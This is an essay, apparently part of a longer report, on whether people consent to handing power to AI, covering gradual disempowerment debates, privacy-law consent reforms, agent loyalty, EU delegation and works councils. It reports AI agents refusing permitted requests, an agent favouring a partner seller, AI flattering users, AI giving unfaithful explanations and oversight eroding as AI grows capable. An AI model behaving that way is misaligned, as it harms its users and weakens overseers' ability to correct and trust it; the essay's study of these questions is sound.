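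But Kulveit and colleagues also predict that governments will stop having to listen to people. The café owner never had a claim to her customers, but every citizen has a claim to a share of political influence. Other citizens can't give away that share by accepting an AI company's terms. No one of them takes it away alone, so it is hard to say who has wronged the citizen who loses it. Rawls had the same difficulty with wealth that builds up through fair deals.

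Withdrawing consent is also much harder for a society than for one person. Ruth could take back most of her affairs over a weekend. A country that had trained hardly any accountants for 15 years would need years to return to human accounting, even if every user switched off the AI on the same day.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need lawyers to deal with the courts. The comparison suggests that such dependence can be tolerable. People put up with needing lawyers partly because they can choose among them, complain about bad ones and have them struck off.

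### Whether people would let it happen

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios like this one leave out much of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In these scenarios, feedback only makes things worse and the public stays passive. But people form opinions, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers struck for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

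Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. People may also react differently, with some growing attached to AI and others resisting it because they resent anything that seems to limit their freedom.

His main idea is that the expectation of very powerful AI can transform a society before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI begins to advance explosively. If enough people believe that AI will take their jobs and their say in government, they may force their leaders to restrict it, which would keep the prediction from coming true.

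This is a fair criticism of how the scenario unfolds, but a weaker one of the mechanism behind it. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why people might not notice and coordinate: a country that restrains AI may lose ground to countries that don't, AI companies will use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion, and automated surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective.

Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He thinks a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it, so the resistance could well lose.

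Whether people resist matters for consent. If large numbers of people strike, march and vote against handing more decisions to AI, nobody can plausibly claim that the public has agreed to it, even if the same people accept terms of service every week. If hardly anyone resists, a defender of accumulated consent may take that as agreement. But on Simmons's conditions, silence counts as consent only if people know they are being asked for it, and in the gradual scenario nobody asks them.

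### Whether AI or a few people would end up with the power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own companies and other assets, and AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn their own money, governments can tax it. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have strong reason to keep control, and truthful AI could warn them if they were losing it. There would also be few enough of them to reach an agreement. These arguments assume that AI does what its operators want. On that assumption, Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

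*Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise warns that obedient AI would give immense power to the people who control it and could produce states that don't answer to their citizens. For most people, this would be little better than losing power to AI. When Ruth gave permissions to an assistant, she didn't agree to be ruled by the software or by the owners of the company behind it.

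In an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, Rob Wiblin raised a more hopeful version of the argument from ownership. If humans own all the AI systems, the profits flow back to humans, who end up richer than ever. Duvenaud agreed that such protections are worth trying, but he worries that states have treated people well because they needed them.

Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and an early advantage may not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People can also keep formal control but lose real influence. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Britain's kings didn't give up that power peacefully, though. Parliament fought a civil war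 against one of them, which lends some support to Davidson's view that powerful people would resist.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI were trustworthy and more capable, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This is close to Raz's argument that authority can rest on serving people well, and it would apply whether or not anyone had clicked "approve". Davidson adds that because the process is gradual, people could study problems as they appear and use AI to help solve them.

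People can respond later only if they still have the power to and want to hear about the problem. Davidson's notes include a scenario in which most of them don't want to hear about it. About 20 AI companies compete for customers, who come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing. A minority wants truthful AI, but most people take its warnings as an attack and ignore careful studies showing that their own AI is less reliable. The high ratings for conversations that could distort users' beliefs make this scenario easier to imagine, but they came from individual chats and are not evidence of how people would react to a warning about society as a whole.

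### Barnett's case that losing power need not be bad

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks humanity could lose power peacefully and gradually without this being bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compares humans with the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost power as a class, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, because the whole economy grew. Many other people, whose interests mattered just as much, became better off. He thinks people could similarly live comfortably alongside AI by trading what they own, much as retirees live on their savings and investments.

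In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objects that the word "disempowerment" covers very different futures. People might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still have a high standard of living, or they might be badly off. He considers the comfortable future acceptable and more or less the default, and he thinks the bad one is less likely.

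In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes between power to do things and power over others. People in Barnett's comfortable future might have plenty of power to do things, such as travel, study and recover from diseases that are now incurable, but little power over the AI systems that run their country.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might stay rich, but they would still count the result as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends it chooses. So part of the disagreement is about how much self-government is worth to people who are comfortable without it. Simmons's view of states suggests an answer for anyone who grounds legitimacy in consent, since a power can treat its subjects well even if they never accepted it.

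The rest of the disagreement is about whether the comfort would last. Barnett points out that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet the law protects us. But the humans who make and enforce that law need the same protection themselves, and they need workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI systems ran the economy and the courts, neither reason for protecting people would hold, and people would depend on the AI systems continuing to respect their rights. Duvenaud, in the interview with Wiblin, therefore treats the fate of the aristocracy as a warning.

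In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also argues that AI systems may deserve some of the power. He expects them to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, even if they don't share our goals. He therefore finds it largely arbitrary to put human values ahead of theirs, and would give them some control over the future, as he would to human children. This challenges the idea that people must consent before they lose power. Few people think the old must give permission before the young can take over, because each generation has its own claim to a say.

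Whether AI systems have such a claim depends on whether they have interests of their own, which is unsettled. Even if they do, they differ from children in how they are created. Parents can't decide what their children will want as adults or quickly produce a million of them. A company that could come close to doing both with AI systems would gain influence over the future whenever it made more copies. The copies might deserve good treatment, but neither that nor its users' clicks would give the company a right to the extra influence.

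## Two proposals for weak consent: limit its force or test understanding

Companies will keep collecting clicks like Ruth's, and the law has to give those clicks some effect. Two proposals from privacy law start from the view that most such clicks aren't real consent. In *Murky Consent*, Solove would treat them only as a weak permission with strict duties attached. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) would count a click only if the company can show that the person understood what mattered. Solove says his arguments apply only to privacy consent, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer present theirs as a reform of privacy law, so applying either proposal to Ruth's assistant means extending it.

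### Solove's weak licence

The law often treats consent like a switch, so that a company either has it or doesn't. Solove thinks most consent to data use falls somewhere in between, and he calls it murky. He would let it serve as a "limited and weak license" that the person can revoke and that a court or regulator may later find invalid. The company would owe her four duties:

1. Obtain consent appropriately. The method has to get stronger as the risk rises. Failing to opt out might be enough for something trivial, while a high risk calls for warnings and delays that prevent snap decisions. Trickery is never acceptable.
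2. Respect reasonable expectations. If people wouldn't reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, a line in the privacy notice doesn't make it permissible.
3. Be loyal. The company has to put the person's interests ahead of its own. Solove would strike out arbitration clauses, like the one that bound the McGintys, unless arbitration left customers no worse off.
4. Avoid unreasonable risk, to the person or to society. Shoppers may buy unhealthy food, but they can't consent to tainted food.

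A person who understood the terms would notice a surprising use of her data, turn down a one-sided bargain and weigh the risks. Hardly anyone can do this for every company, so Solove would use these duties to make companies responsible for offering terms that she could sensibly have accepted.

He also wants companies to feel unsure of their permission. He argues that a recorded "yes" may embolden them to do more with people's data, even if the person clicked only to dismiss a banner. Uncertainty should make them cautious, though it could also lead them to drop useful services because they can't predict what a regulator will find unreasonable.

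Murky consent would do little to support the case for accumulated consent. If each of Ruth's permissions covers only what she could reasonably expect, ten of them don't cover a combination she had no reason to expect.

### Who decides what is good for the user

Solove's proposal is open to the objection that it is paternalistic. He writes that murky consent should be invalid "if it is a bad deal for people", and somebody other than the user would have to judge that. Elsewhere he says he doesn't want a nanny state, and that reasonable people take disadvantageous risks, such as buying lottery tickets. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a lottery ticket is a bad deal. The narrower version, which voids consent only when the risk is unreasonable, is easier to defend.

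Solove also answers that a company that wants to do something unexpected may still seek a person's actual consent, though he thinks this will be difficult to get. The duties would then mainly override consent that people gave by clicking without thinking, which takes little away from their autonomy. But this answer works only if there is some way to tell a real decision from a murky one.

Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, an invited response to Solove, looks for one in contract law. She agrees with much of his argument but objects to letting companies use weaker methods when the risk is low. It is unclear where low risk ends, and she thinks any consent that a company relies on should be meaningful. She recommends adapting four questions from *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), a federal case about online terms:

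1. Is there good evidence that the user knew she was agreeing to more than an offer of goods or services?
2. Did the design of the site make the terms easy to find?
3. Did the button or sign-in process obscure how important they were?
4. Did the company draw her attention to terms that would change her usual rights?

A customer could then be bound by some terms and not others. This test is more demanding than the one the McGintys faced, but it still depends mainly on what the company showed people, who may not have understood it. Elvy accepts that consent has limits, and she thinks the law should sometimes stop people from waiving their privacy rights, as California already does for rights under its consumer privacy act.

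### Making the company prove understanding

Frischmann and Rajtmajer think a click should change what a company may do only if the person actually consents, which they think requires both intention and understanding. This is close to Hurd's view that consent is a state of mind. Frischmann and Rajtmajer criticise scholars who call consent murky but would still tolerate it. They think a company that relies on murky consent has power nobody gave it, even if it behaves well.

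Under Ma and colleagues' standard, demonstrably informed consent, whoever drafts the terms and designs the screen must produce reliable evidence that the person understood the consequential terms. European law already makes companies prove consent, but Ma and colleagues point out that this mainly means proving that the person agreed, not that she understood the terms.

The evidence would come from friction, a small, deliberate delay or effort. A company might pick out the few terms that matter most, explain them plainly, ask questions about them, and send anyone who answers wrong back to the explanation. Frischmann and Rajtmajer note that employers already do this in online ethics training. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss one another's work, adds that if companies had to teach customers their terms, every extra term would be costly, whereas now they can add terms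 almost for free.

### What the experiments found

Frischmann and Rajtmajer cite early experiments as evidence that this is feasible, and they and their colleagues published two in 2026. In one, *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (Ma, Joshi and colleagues), 128 adults created a password to log in to what they thought was only a survey. Everyone saw a password-strength meter. Three groups also got tips when their password broke a rule. One group got short tips, another got longer tips with reasons, and the third got longer tips with at least one "Why?" that they had to open. After the survey, everyone created another password without tips and took a quiz.

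People who had seen tips fixed 92% to 94% of the problems in their second password. The group without tips has no matching figure, so the tips may not account for all of those fixes. On quiz questions about symbols, people who had to open an explanation got 91.7% right, compared with 47.8% for those who saw only the meter. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference in the other quiz comparisons they tested between tips and no tips. Participants also followed rules they couldn't identify on the quiz more often than they identified rules they didn't follow, so a person's behaviour may not show what she has understood.

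In the other experiment, 293 parents read the privacy policy of a children's learning app. Parents in three of the six groups could agree only if they got at least five of six quiz questions right, and those who failed could review the material and try again. The second column of figures combines the passes from both attempts.

| How parents saw the policy | Passed first time | Passed within two tries | Found the process a burden |
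|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | No second try | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | No second try | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, in timed sections | 30.6% | No second try | 24.5% |
| Highlighted, with explanations | 20.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Highlighted, with explanations, in timed sections | 14.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 41.7% | 54.2% | 31.2% |

The slides did best, but the slides' advantage over plain text on the first try could have been due to chance after Ma and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons. Highlighting alone made almost no difference. This is a problem for Elvy's approach, because a company can draw attention to an important term and most people may still not understand it. Asking people whether they understand can't replace a quiz either, since 81.5% of the parents who saw plain text said they understood.

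Of the 151 parents who had to pass the quiz, 84 failed twice and so could not consent. Two-thirds of those who retook it improved, but the questions were the same, so some may have remembered them. Among parents with a high school education, 11.8% passed at the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. The study was too small to establish that difference, but if it is real, a comprehension test would exclude less educated people more often. Frischmann and Rajtmajer's proposal is also open to the charge of paternalism, because an adult who failed the test would be refused the app even if she wanted it and accepted the risk.

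They could reply that people who fail twice on a short policy were never giving informed consent, and that a company losing half its customers would soon write a clearer policy. But the company might also make the quiz easier. Nobody in the experiment was enrolling a real child, so parents with more at stake might have tried harder.

### Whether testing can scale

Solove's main objection to any stricter form of consent is that people get too many requests to deal with. *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, similarly concludes that "informed consent at scale is a myth". The Americans in the cookie experiment visited 53 different sites a week. If each site required a two-minute comprehension check, the checks would take them about an hour and three-quarters a week, and they would probably learn to guess the answers, as they have learned to dismiss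 banners.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer's standard covers only consequential terms, so it wouldn't require a quiz on every site, and they name five contexts where they think the case for it is strong. But users would still have to take the tests. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent already shifts the work of gathering information and making decisions from companies to individuals. Comprehension checks would return some of that work to companies, which would have to explain their terms, but would also give users more to do.

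The proposals could work together, with tests for a few serious decisions and Solove's duties for the rest. Solove already wants measures that slow people down when the risk is high, but he doesn't believe they make fictional consent real. His worry about emboldened companies applies even more to a company that has a customer's test score on file. Frischmann and Rajtmajer would presumably reject the idea that a click the user didn't understand gives a company even a weak licence.

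In the United States, a law requiring either approach might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Frischmann and Benesch, writing about rules that require friction, call the amendment a major obstacle to almost any regulation of how companies design digital technology.

### Removing Ruth's spending cap

Ruth removed her $200 cap to get a $260 heating bill paid. Solove discusses a similar choice between repeated requests and one broad permission. An American law used to require consent each time a company disclosed which video someone had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed a single consent to cover every video for two years. That saved people trouble, but a person giving blanket consent may not think of a film she would rather keep private. Ruth, likewise, was thinking of her heating bill and may not have considered the other payments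 her cap would have stopped.

If Solove's proposal were extended to the assistant, the company could no longer offer a bare "remove cap" button while a bill was overdue. It would have to warn her that the change had no upper limit, and probably make her wait or confirm. The duty of loyalty would require it to suggest a $300 cap, or an exception for heating, if that would serve her better. Even after she removed the cap, the company couldn't assume that she expected it to pay every household bill, however large. It would have to check an unusual $4,000 invoice with her, and perhaps keep some limit on payments even though she had removed the cap.

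This would take Ruth very little time. She would lose some freedom, because she might not be able to get an unlimited arrangement even if she wanted one. She would also have to rely on a regulator to enforce the duties, and Solove warns that if enforcement is weak, companies will comply in name only.

Demonstrably informed consent, extended in the same way, would require Ruth to show that she understood the change before she could click to approve it. The assistant might ask her what it would do if a roofer's bill for $2,400 arrived while she was on holiday. If she said it would ask her first, the assistant would explain that it would pay the bill, and then ask another question. If she got that wrong too, the $200 cap would stay, and she would have to pay the heating bill herself.

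The check might take a minute or two, and it could well change her mind, since imagining the roofer's bill is a good way to discover that she wants a $300 cap. If she understood and removed the cap anyway, her decision would be much better evidence of consent than the original click. But the company would choose the questions, and it has little reason to ask about the consequences most likely to put her off. It also couldn't have tested her in September on an insurance offer that didn't come up until November. Ma and colleagues measured understanding right after people read the policy, but a permission to pay bills may last for years.

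### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

Some failures have nothing to do with what the user understood. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within the limit she set and understood. A comprehension check wouldn't have helped her, but a duty of loyalty would have, because a human agent who did this would breach that duty.

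Solove's duty of loyalty is about personal data, but other researchers have proposed one for AI agents. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) reports that no rule currently requires companies to disclose such conflicts of interest. It recommends a duty of loyalty for the developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. According to Forkast, a news site, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 called the AI AGENT Act, which would impose similar duties that users couldn't waive. If users could waive them, a company could put a waiver in its terms and get agreement with a click. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) notes that AI companies' consumer terms currently don't generally commit them to acting as fiduciaries, people legally bound to put someone else's interests first.

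Loyalty can be hard to put into practice. The same Stanford project, Loyal Agents, tested a model on 47 invented scenarios and found that it sometimes refused requests within its authority because of doubts about permission. Such an agent might leave Ruth's heating bill unpaid even after she had removed the cap. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, will work on AI agents that act very fast and whose decisions people can't interpret. That is a serious problem when favouritism is subtle, but a regulator could find a commission paid by an insurer without interpreting the model.

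Loyalty also limits how an agent may use its power, but it doesn't justify the agent having that power. A stranger who managed Ruth's savings entirely for her benefit would still have had no right to do so.

### People who never clicked

Suppose the bills come out of an account that Ruth shares with her husband. Removing the cap exposes his money as well as hers, and Ruth could score full marks on a comprehension check without his knowing about it. A duty of loyalty to her might even work against him if she wants to spend their savings in ways he would object to. The company could ask him too, but it couldn't practically ask everyone whose letters the assistant reads.

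Solove goes further than Frischmann and Rajtmajer, because he would invalidate consent that creates an unreasonable risk to society. His example is clauses that send disputes to private arbitration. If enough customers accept them, courts hear fewer consumer cases and the law stops developing, which affects people who never accepted the clauses. A similar rule for AI agents could forbid some arrangements even if every user understood and wanted them. But a court or regulator would decide which risks were unreasonable, so the rule would protect the people affected without giving them a say.

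## Powers transferred step by step: the European Union, public agencies and works councils

Countries have also handed over power in small steps. The member states of the European Union began by treaty with coal and steel in 1951, added a common market in 1957 and agreed on a monetary union in 1992. Germany's parliament approved each treaty. In 2009 the country's constitutional court had to decide whether parliament could also approve the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the Union still more power.

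The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) describes how this gradual method began. After the war there were plans for a European federation, but France's National Assembly rejected a common defence force, and governments turned to the economy instead. They hoped that economic ties would eventually make political union look like "the only logical next step". In much the same way, Ruth's new insurance led her to look for a new doctor.

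### What the German court required

Members of parliament and private citizens challenged the treaty. The citizens could sue because the court reads the right to vote as a right to elect a parliament that still has important things to decide. Germany could violate that right by giving away enough of parliament's powers, even if elections continued.

The judges unanimously let the treaty stand, according to the court's press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). But they blocked ratification until parliament rewrote an accompanying law that gave it too little say over later changes. Parliament did so, and the treaty took effect that December. The judges set these conditions for transferring powers:

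1. The transfer must be specific. Parliament can't give the Union a blanket authorisation, because voters couldn't then hold parliament responsible for what the Union did with it.
2. The Union must not be able to extend its own powers.
3. Some later changes need fresh approval from parliament, even though the treaty already provides for them.
4. Germany must be able to leave, and neither the Union nor the other members may stop it.
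5. Democratic control has to grow along with the Union's power. If it falls too far behind, Germany must press for change and, in an extreme case, refuse to take any further part.

The third condition mattered most in practice. The treaty contained "bridging clauses", which let governments give up their national vetoes in an area without negotiating a new treaty. National parliaments could object to the most general of these changes. The court ruled that a chance to object was no substitute for approval, so Germany's representative could agree only after parliament had passed a law. For narrower changes already spelled out in the treaty, parliament still had to approve but didn't need to pass a law.

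The judges accepted that parliament can't foresee everything, that any institution with real powers will come to pursue its own aims, and that an act of approval can only outline a programme. But a step that irrevocably ended Germany's sovereignty, such as joining a European federal state, would need a direct decision by the German people.

Applying the judges' conditions to Ruth is only an analogy, since they weren't writing about AI. The analogy partly supports the case for accumulated consent, because the court accepted that decades of separate approvals had validly given the Union a great deal of power. However, the court didn't treat those approvals as permission for further transfers. By the same standard, the users whom Anthropic switched to auto mode in August didn't approve the change just by having a chance to object.

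The court's distinction between spelled-out and open-ended changes suggests a practical way to decide how much consent a software change needs, without treating every setting like an act of parliament. If Ruth's assistant has a $200 cap, it could ask her to quickly confirm a $260 heating bill, because she already had that kind of payment in mind. Letting it choose her doctor would require a new decision from her, with an explanation of what she was handing over.

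### Whether the judges overrode elected consent

Germany's elected representatives had voted for the treaty, and many legal scholars thought the judges should not have added conditions. *On the Lissabon-Urteil* (2009), an editorial in the European Constitutional Law Review, reports that most academic reactions were very critical. The scholar Martin Nettesheim accused the court of "incapacitating politics". The editorial finds it paradoxical that judges, in the name of democracy, put an insurmountable obstacle in the way of representative democracy. Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court Says 'Ja Zu Deutschland!'*, go further and accuse the court of making itself the sole arbiter of Germany's constitutional future, "even above the people themselves". Niedobitek (2009) objects that the court restricted the freedom of parliament and government to decide how they deal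 with each other.

Some of the conditions are easy to defend against this charge. Requiring a fresh vote gives parliament more control, and parliament can still approve the transfer. The rule against irrevocable transfers takes a decision away from parliament but gives it to the voters. Members of parliament hold their power on the voters' behalf and for a few years at a time, so it is reasonable to say they can't give it away permanently.

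The criticism is stronger against the judges' list of areas where Germany must keep substantial control, which include criminal law, the armed forces, the budget, social policy and schools. According to the editorial, this list leaves very little room for new transfers, even if parliament wants them. Solove's proposal raised a similar difficulty, since a regulator with the power to cancel bad deals can also cancel a deal the customer wanted.

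Even so, the editorial grants that the court's worry about democracy has merit. Union politics is hard for voters to follow, and a German member of the European Parliament represented about 857,000 people, compared with about 67,000 for a Maltese member. If voters can barely influence an institution, their representatives have good reason to be careful about giving it more power.

The Union also has a weaker check. National parliaments can object to a draft law on the ground that member states should deal with the matter themselves. If parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may then go ahead anyway (Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said this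 was because governments didn't support the draft. Rost uses the case to argue that controls on a powerful AI would have to be effective as well as formally available.

### How legislatures delegate to expert agencies

Legislatures also delegate to agencies within their own countries. Members of the US Congress can't work out the safe level of every air pollutant, so they pass a law telling the Environmental Protection Agency to do it. American administrative law then controls the agency in several ways:

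- **A stated purpose.** Congress has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. On questions of great importance, it must say very clearly that it is delegating the decision.
- **Public comment.** The agency usually publishes a proposed rule and has to consider what people say about it.
- **Reasons.** The agency must explain its decision using the evidence it had, and can't make up a better justification afterwards.
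- **Judicial review.** People whom a rule harms can challenge it in court.
- **Taking power back.** Congress can amend or repeal the law that gave the agency its power.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions concern how broadly old permissions should be read. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the agency had relied on a provision of a decades-old clean air law to shift electricity generation away from coal across the country. The court held that Congress would have had to clearly authorise a change that large. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, including the laws that give them their powers. The German judges expressed a similar concern when they said the Union must not be able to extend its own powers. Claude Code's classifier made the kind of mistake these rules are meant to prevent when it interpreted a request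 to "clean up" a proposed change too broadly.

The duty to give reasons lets judges check a decision they couldn't have made themselves. In a 1983 case, a US agency had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it thought the seat belts wouldn't work well. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see that omission without knowing which device saved more lives.

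### What this offers for delegation to AI

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies these rules to AI systems that help govern other AI systems. Agencies know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they may stop serving their original purpose, for example because an industry has captured them. Caputo thinks AI systems present the same two problems. He therefore recommends delegating to them for limited purposes and requiring them to give reasons and consider public comments. He also recommends that humans make or closely supervise some decisions, such as those about what level of risk counts as critical and about the military use of autonomous AI.

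Caputo accepts delegation because Congress couldn't do all of its agencies' work and remain a representative legislature. He suggests that an AI company might reasonably let an AI system decide where to look for safety problems if the system explains its choices and a human approves any large shift. An AI system might also propose the threshold at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would decide whether to adopt it.

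Caputo says that in many areas administrative law doesn't fit the problems of AI governance, and that the law itself is changing quickly, but he doesn't examine the mismatches in detail. He also notes that AI governance still lacks the oversight tools developed in administrative law.

According to Rost, delegation works as long as the people who delegate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the power back. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But Rost argues that with an AI far more capable than its overseers, all of them would weaken together, because each requires overseers who can evaluate what the AI does.

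Rost is discussing a hypothetical superintelligent authority, which is nothing like an assistant that pays bills. But Ruth has a mild version of the same problem. She can easily see whether the electricity bill was paid, but it could take her days to find out whether another insurer would have been better.

The duty to give reasons may also work less well for AI. An agency's explanation refers to documents that a judge can read, and officials can lose their jobs for lying about them. An AI system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that studying AI systems' inner workings and monitoring their reasoning could eventually show more about their motives than anyone can learn about the motives of officials. But Rost argues that current methods identify individual features inside a model without explaining its decisions.

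Some of these rules would easily apply to household assistants, though neither Caputo nor Rost is writing about them. Ruth could have told her assistant to find cheaper insurance that her current doctor accepts. The assistant could have shown her which policies it rejected and why. Even if she couldn't judge which policy was best, she would probably have noticed that the chosen one excluded her doctor.

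An AI company could adopt such procedures voluntarily. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) doubts that voluntary procedures would be enough for systems that affect the public. He discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. In his view, such a board can make the company's rules fairer in practice, but it can't explain why Meta should be the one making rules for so much public speech.

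Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, but his distinction matters just as much on Simmons's view.

### Works councils and AI at work

German employees can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with their employer. According to *Germany* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that allow conclusions about employees' behaviour or performance. This covers most software. Co-determination means that the employer must reach agreement with the council, not just consult it. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

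Germany updated its works council rules for AI in 2021. A works council can now call in an expert to assess the firm's use of AI when it needs one for its work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use*. It also has a right to be informed when the employer plans to use AI in work processes or in guidelines for selecting staff. In 2020, a parliamentary commission had concluded that labour rights needed updating to keep up with AI, according to FGvW's *Artificial Intelligence and German labor rights*. Because the rules mention AI explicitly, they bear on AI at work directly and not just by analogy.

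Suppose a call centre with 400 employees wants to use software that scores every call. If the employer asked each person to click "agree", most would probably do so, because refusing would be conspicuous and might hurt their chances of promotion. The works council can refuse without exposing any individual employee. It might accept the software for training but not for dismissals, insist on a six-month trial, and require new talks before the software starts ranking employees by sales.

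The council also makes it worthwhile for somebody to read the terms, because one careful reading serves hundreds of people. If an expert spends 40 hours examining the software, that comes to six minutes per employee. No single employee would spend 40 hours on it, for the same reason that Ruth didn't read her assistant's terms.

Employers complain about the cost and delay. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that these rights may significantly affect timetables and plans. In September 2026 employers proposed limiting and speeding up works councils' involvement in some cases, so that firms could act more freely in a crisis or a restructuring (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the idea (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). By December, employers and unions had agreed a common position on the opportunities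 of AI but not on the role of co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

Klengel and Wenckebach (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, work, power imbalance and democracy*, argue that AI at work requires collective rights. Both work for a foundation linked to the unions, so their support for works councils is no surprise. But one council has little influence over a product that thousands of firms buy, and Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, acknowledges that although works councils are doing their best to reduce the risks, in the medium term they need standards that apply beyond a single firm.

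### How collective approval compares with one person's consent

The table applies the five questions about consent to these institutions. The comparison is an inference from how they work.

| | One user's clicks | Transfers to the EU | Public agencies | Works councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed? | Users rarely read the terms | Parliament has committees and staff | Agencies publish evidence and reasons | The council can call in an expert |
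| A real choice? | Each user must refuse alone | Parliament can vote no | Congress can refuse to delegate | The council can refuse, but a committee may then decide |
| Does it cover what followed? | Often unclear | Open-ended changes need fresh approval | Courts compare the action with the law | The agreement can list permitted uses |
| Can they take it back? | Usually, though the effects may last | Germany can leave the Union | Congress can change the law | The council can end an agreement, but its terms often stay in force until a new one |
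| Who else does it affect? | People who never clicked | Voters who opposed the transfer | The public, who can comment | Staff who disagree, and outsiders such as customers |

Collective approval does better on the first and third questions, mainly because somebody has the time and the duty to look at the details. It doesn't always do better on the fourth. Ruth can switch off her assistant in a minute, while Britain took more than three and a half years to leave the Union after voting to leave.

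Collective approval differs in a more basic way from consent, which Hurd and Simmons understand as something each person gives for herself. A call-centre worker who voted against every member of the works council hasn't consented to the scoring software, and the council can't consent for her. So collective approval has to get its authority from something else, such as every employee having an equal vote and the firm being unable to easily run a different system for each of them.

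Simmons would not accept that a majority's vote can replace the consent of the people who lost. Even on his view, though, the worker has been treated better than Ruth's husband. The worker could vote and complain to a representative, whereas the husband found out about his new insurer after the assistant had chosen it. Customers whose calls the software records are in the husband's position, since the works council doesn't represent them.

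### Why individual rights don't add up to collective control

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a people's capacity to understand, challenge and shape the systems that govern it is more than the sum of individual rights to challenge decisions. One reason it gives is that harm can build up across many decisions without being visible in any one of them.

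Suppose software wrongly rejects 6% of benefit claims from people with irregular earnings and 2% of everyone else's. Every claimant has a right to appeal, and everyone who appeals wins. The appeals officer sees one file at a time, so nobody learns that one group faces three times the error rate. Discovering the disparity requires access to all the files, and correcting it requires the power to change the software.

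Individual rights help people to organise. Claimants can compare notes, form an association and sue together, and collective control would be much weaker without those rights. But the association would still need the data and an institution able to order a change, and another individual right for each claimant wouldn't supply either. Consent has the same limit. A million users may each be able to switch off their own assistant, but that doesn't give them a way to decide together how far insurers or banks should rely on AI.

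In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that AI tools that collect people's opinions and summarise where they agree can help people understand one another and find common ground, but they warn against making the results binding. They recall Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", in which a computer interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country. In their view, a computer cannot discover a fixed public will because none exists. People's preferences depend partly on how they are asked and on what they hear from others. The same objection would apply to anyone who hoped to avoid the slow work of institutions by having AI calculate what the public wants, and to a company that added up millions of clicks and called the total public approval.

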